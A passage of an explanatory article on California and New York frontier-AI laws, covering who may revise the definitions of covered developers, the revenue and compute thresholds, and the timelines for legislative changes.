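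Newsom will leave the legislation to his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. In a statement that Newsom reproduced, Becerra said he would work with the Legislature from January on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. If lawmakers attach these duties to the present definitions, a wrong classification will matter much more. A laboratory with revenue just below $500 million might then avoid both permanent inspectors and the duty to publish a framework.

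### Who may change the definitions

California has become more cautious about letting officials change the scope of its AI laws, as the table shows.

| Text | Who may revise the scope | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency, with the approval of a new state board | Could change the operations thresholds but not the dollar amounts, apart from inflation |
| SB 53 draft of 8 July 2025 | Attorney general | Could redefine "large developer" but not add developers that were less well-resourced or far behind the frontier |
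| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature | The Department of Technology only gives advice |
| 2026 RAISE text | Legislature, with some room for the new state office to make rules | The office has general rulemaking power and makes recommendations from 2028 |

In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the agency's power covered the thresholds for both original training and fine-tuning. If the agency had not issued new figures by 1 January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did.

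The July draft of SB 53 would have given the attorney general broader power, allowing a regulation to replace the whole definition of a covered developer and not just a number. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have had to weigh essentially the same five considerations that now guide the Department of Technology. The attorney general would also have had to send the Legislature a proposal for dealing with smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, if they appeared to create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted section on the review contains no such duty, and the Legislature kept only a finding that it might need another law for these developers.

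New York's office may be able to clarify the state's definitions without new legislation. An agency with general rulemaking power can usually interpret unclear words in a statute but cannot replace a number that the legislature chose. The office might be able to specify which reinforcement learning operations count toward the compute threshold, but it probably could not raise that threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations.

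SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. If lawmakers act on the department's first recommendations on the same schedule, even uncontroversial changes to the definitions will not take effect until 1 January 2028, a year after the department's deadline and 19 months after it stopped taking public input. Lawmakers could move faster with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.
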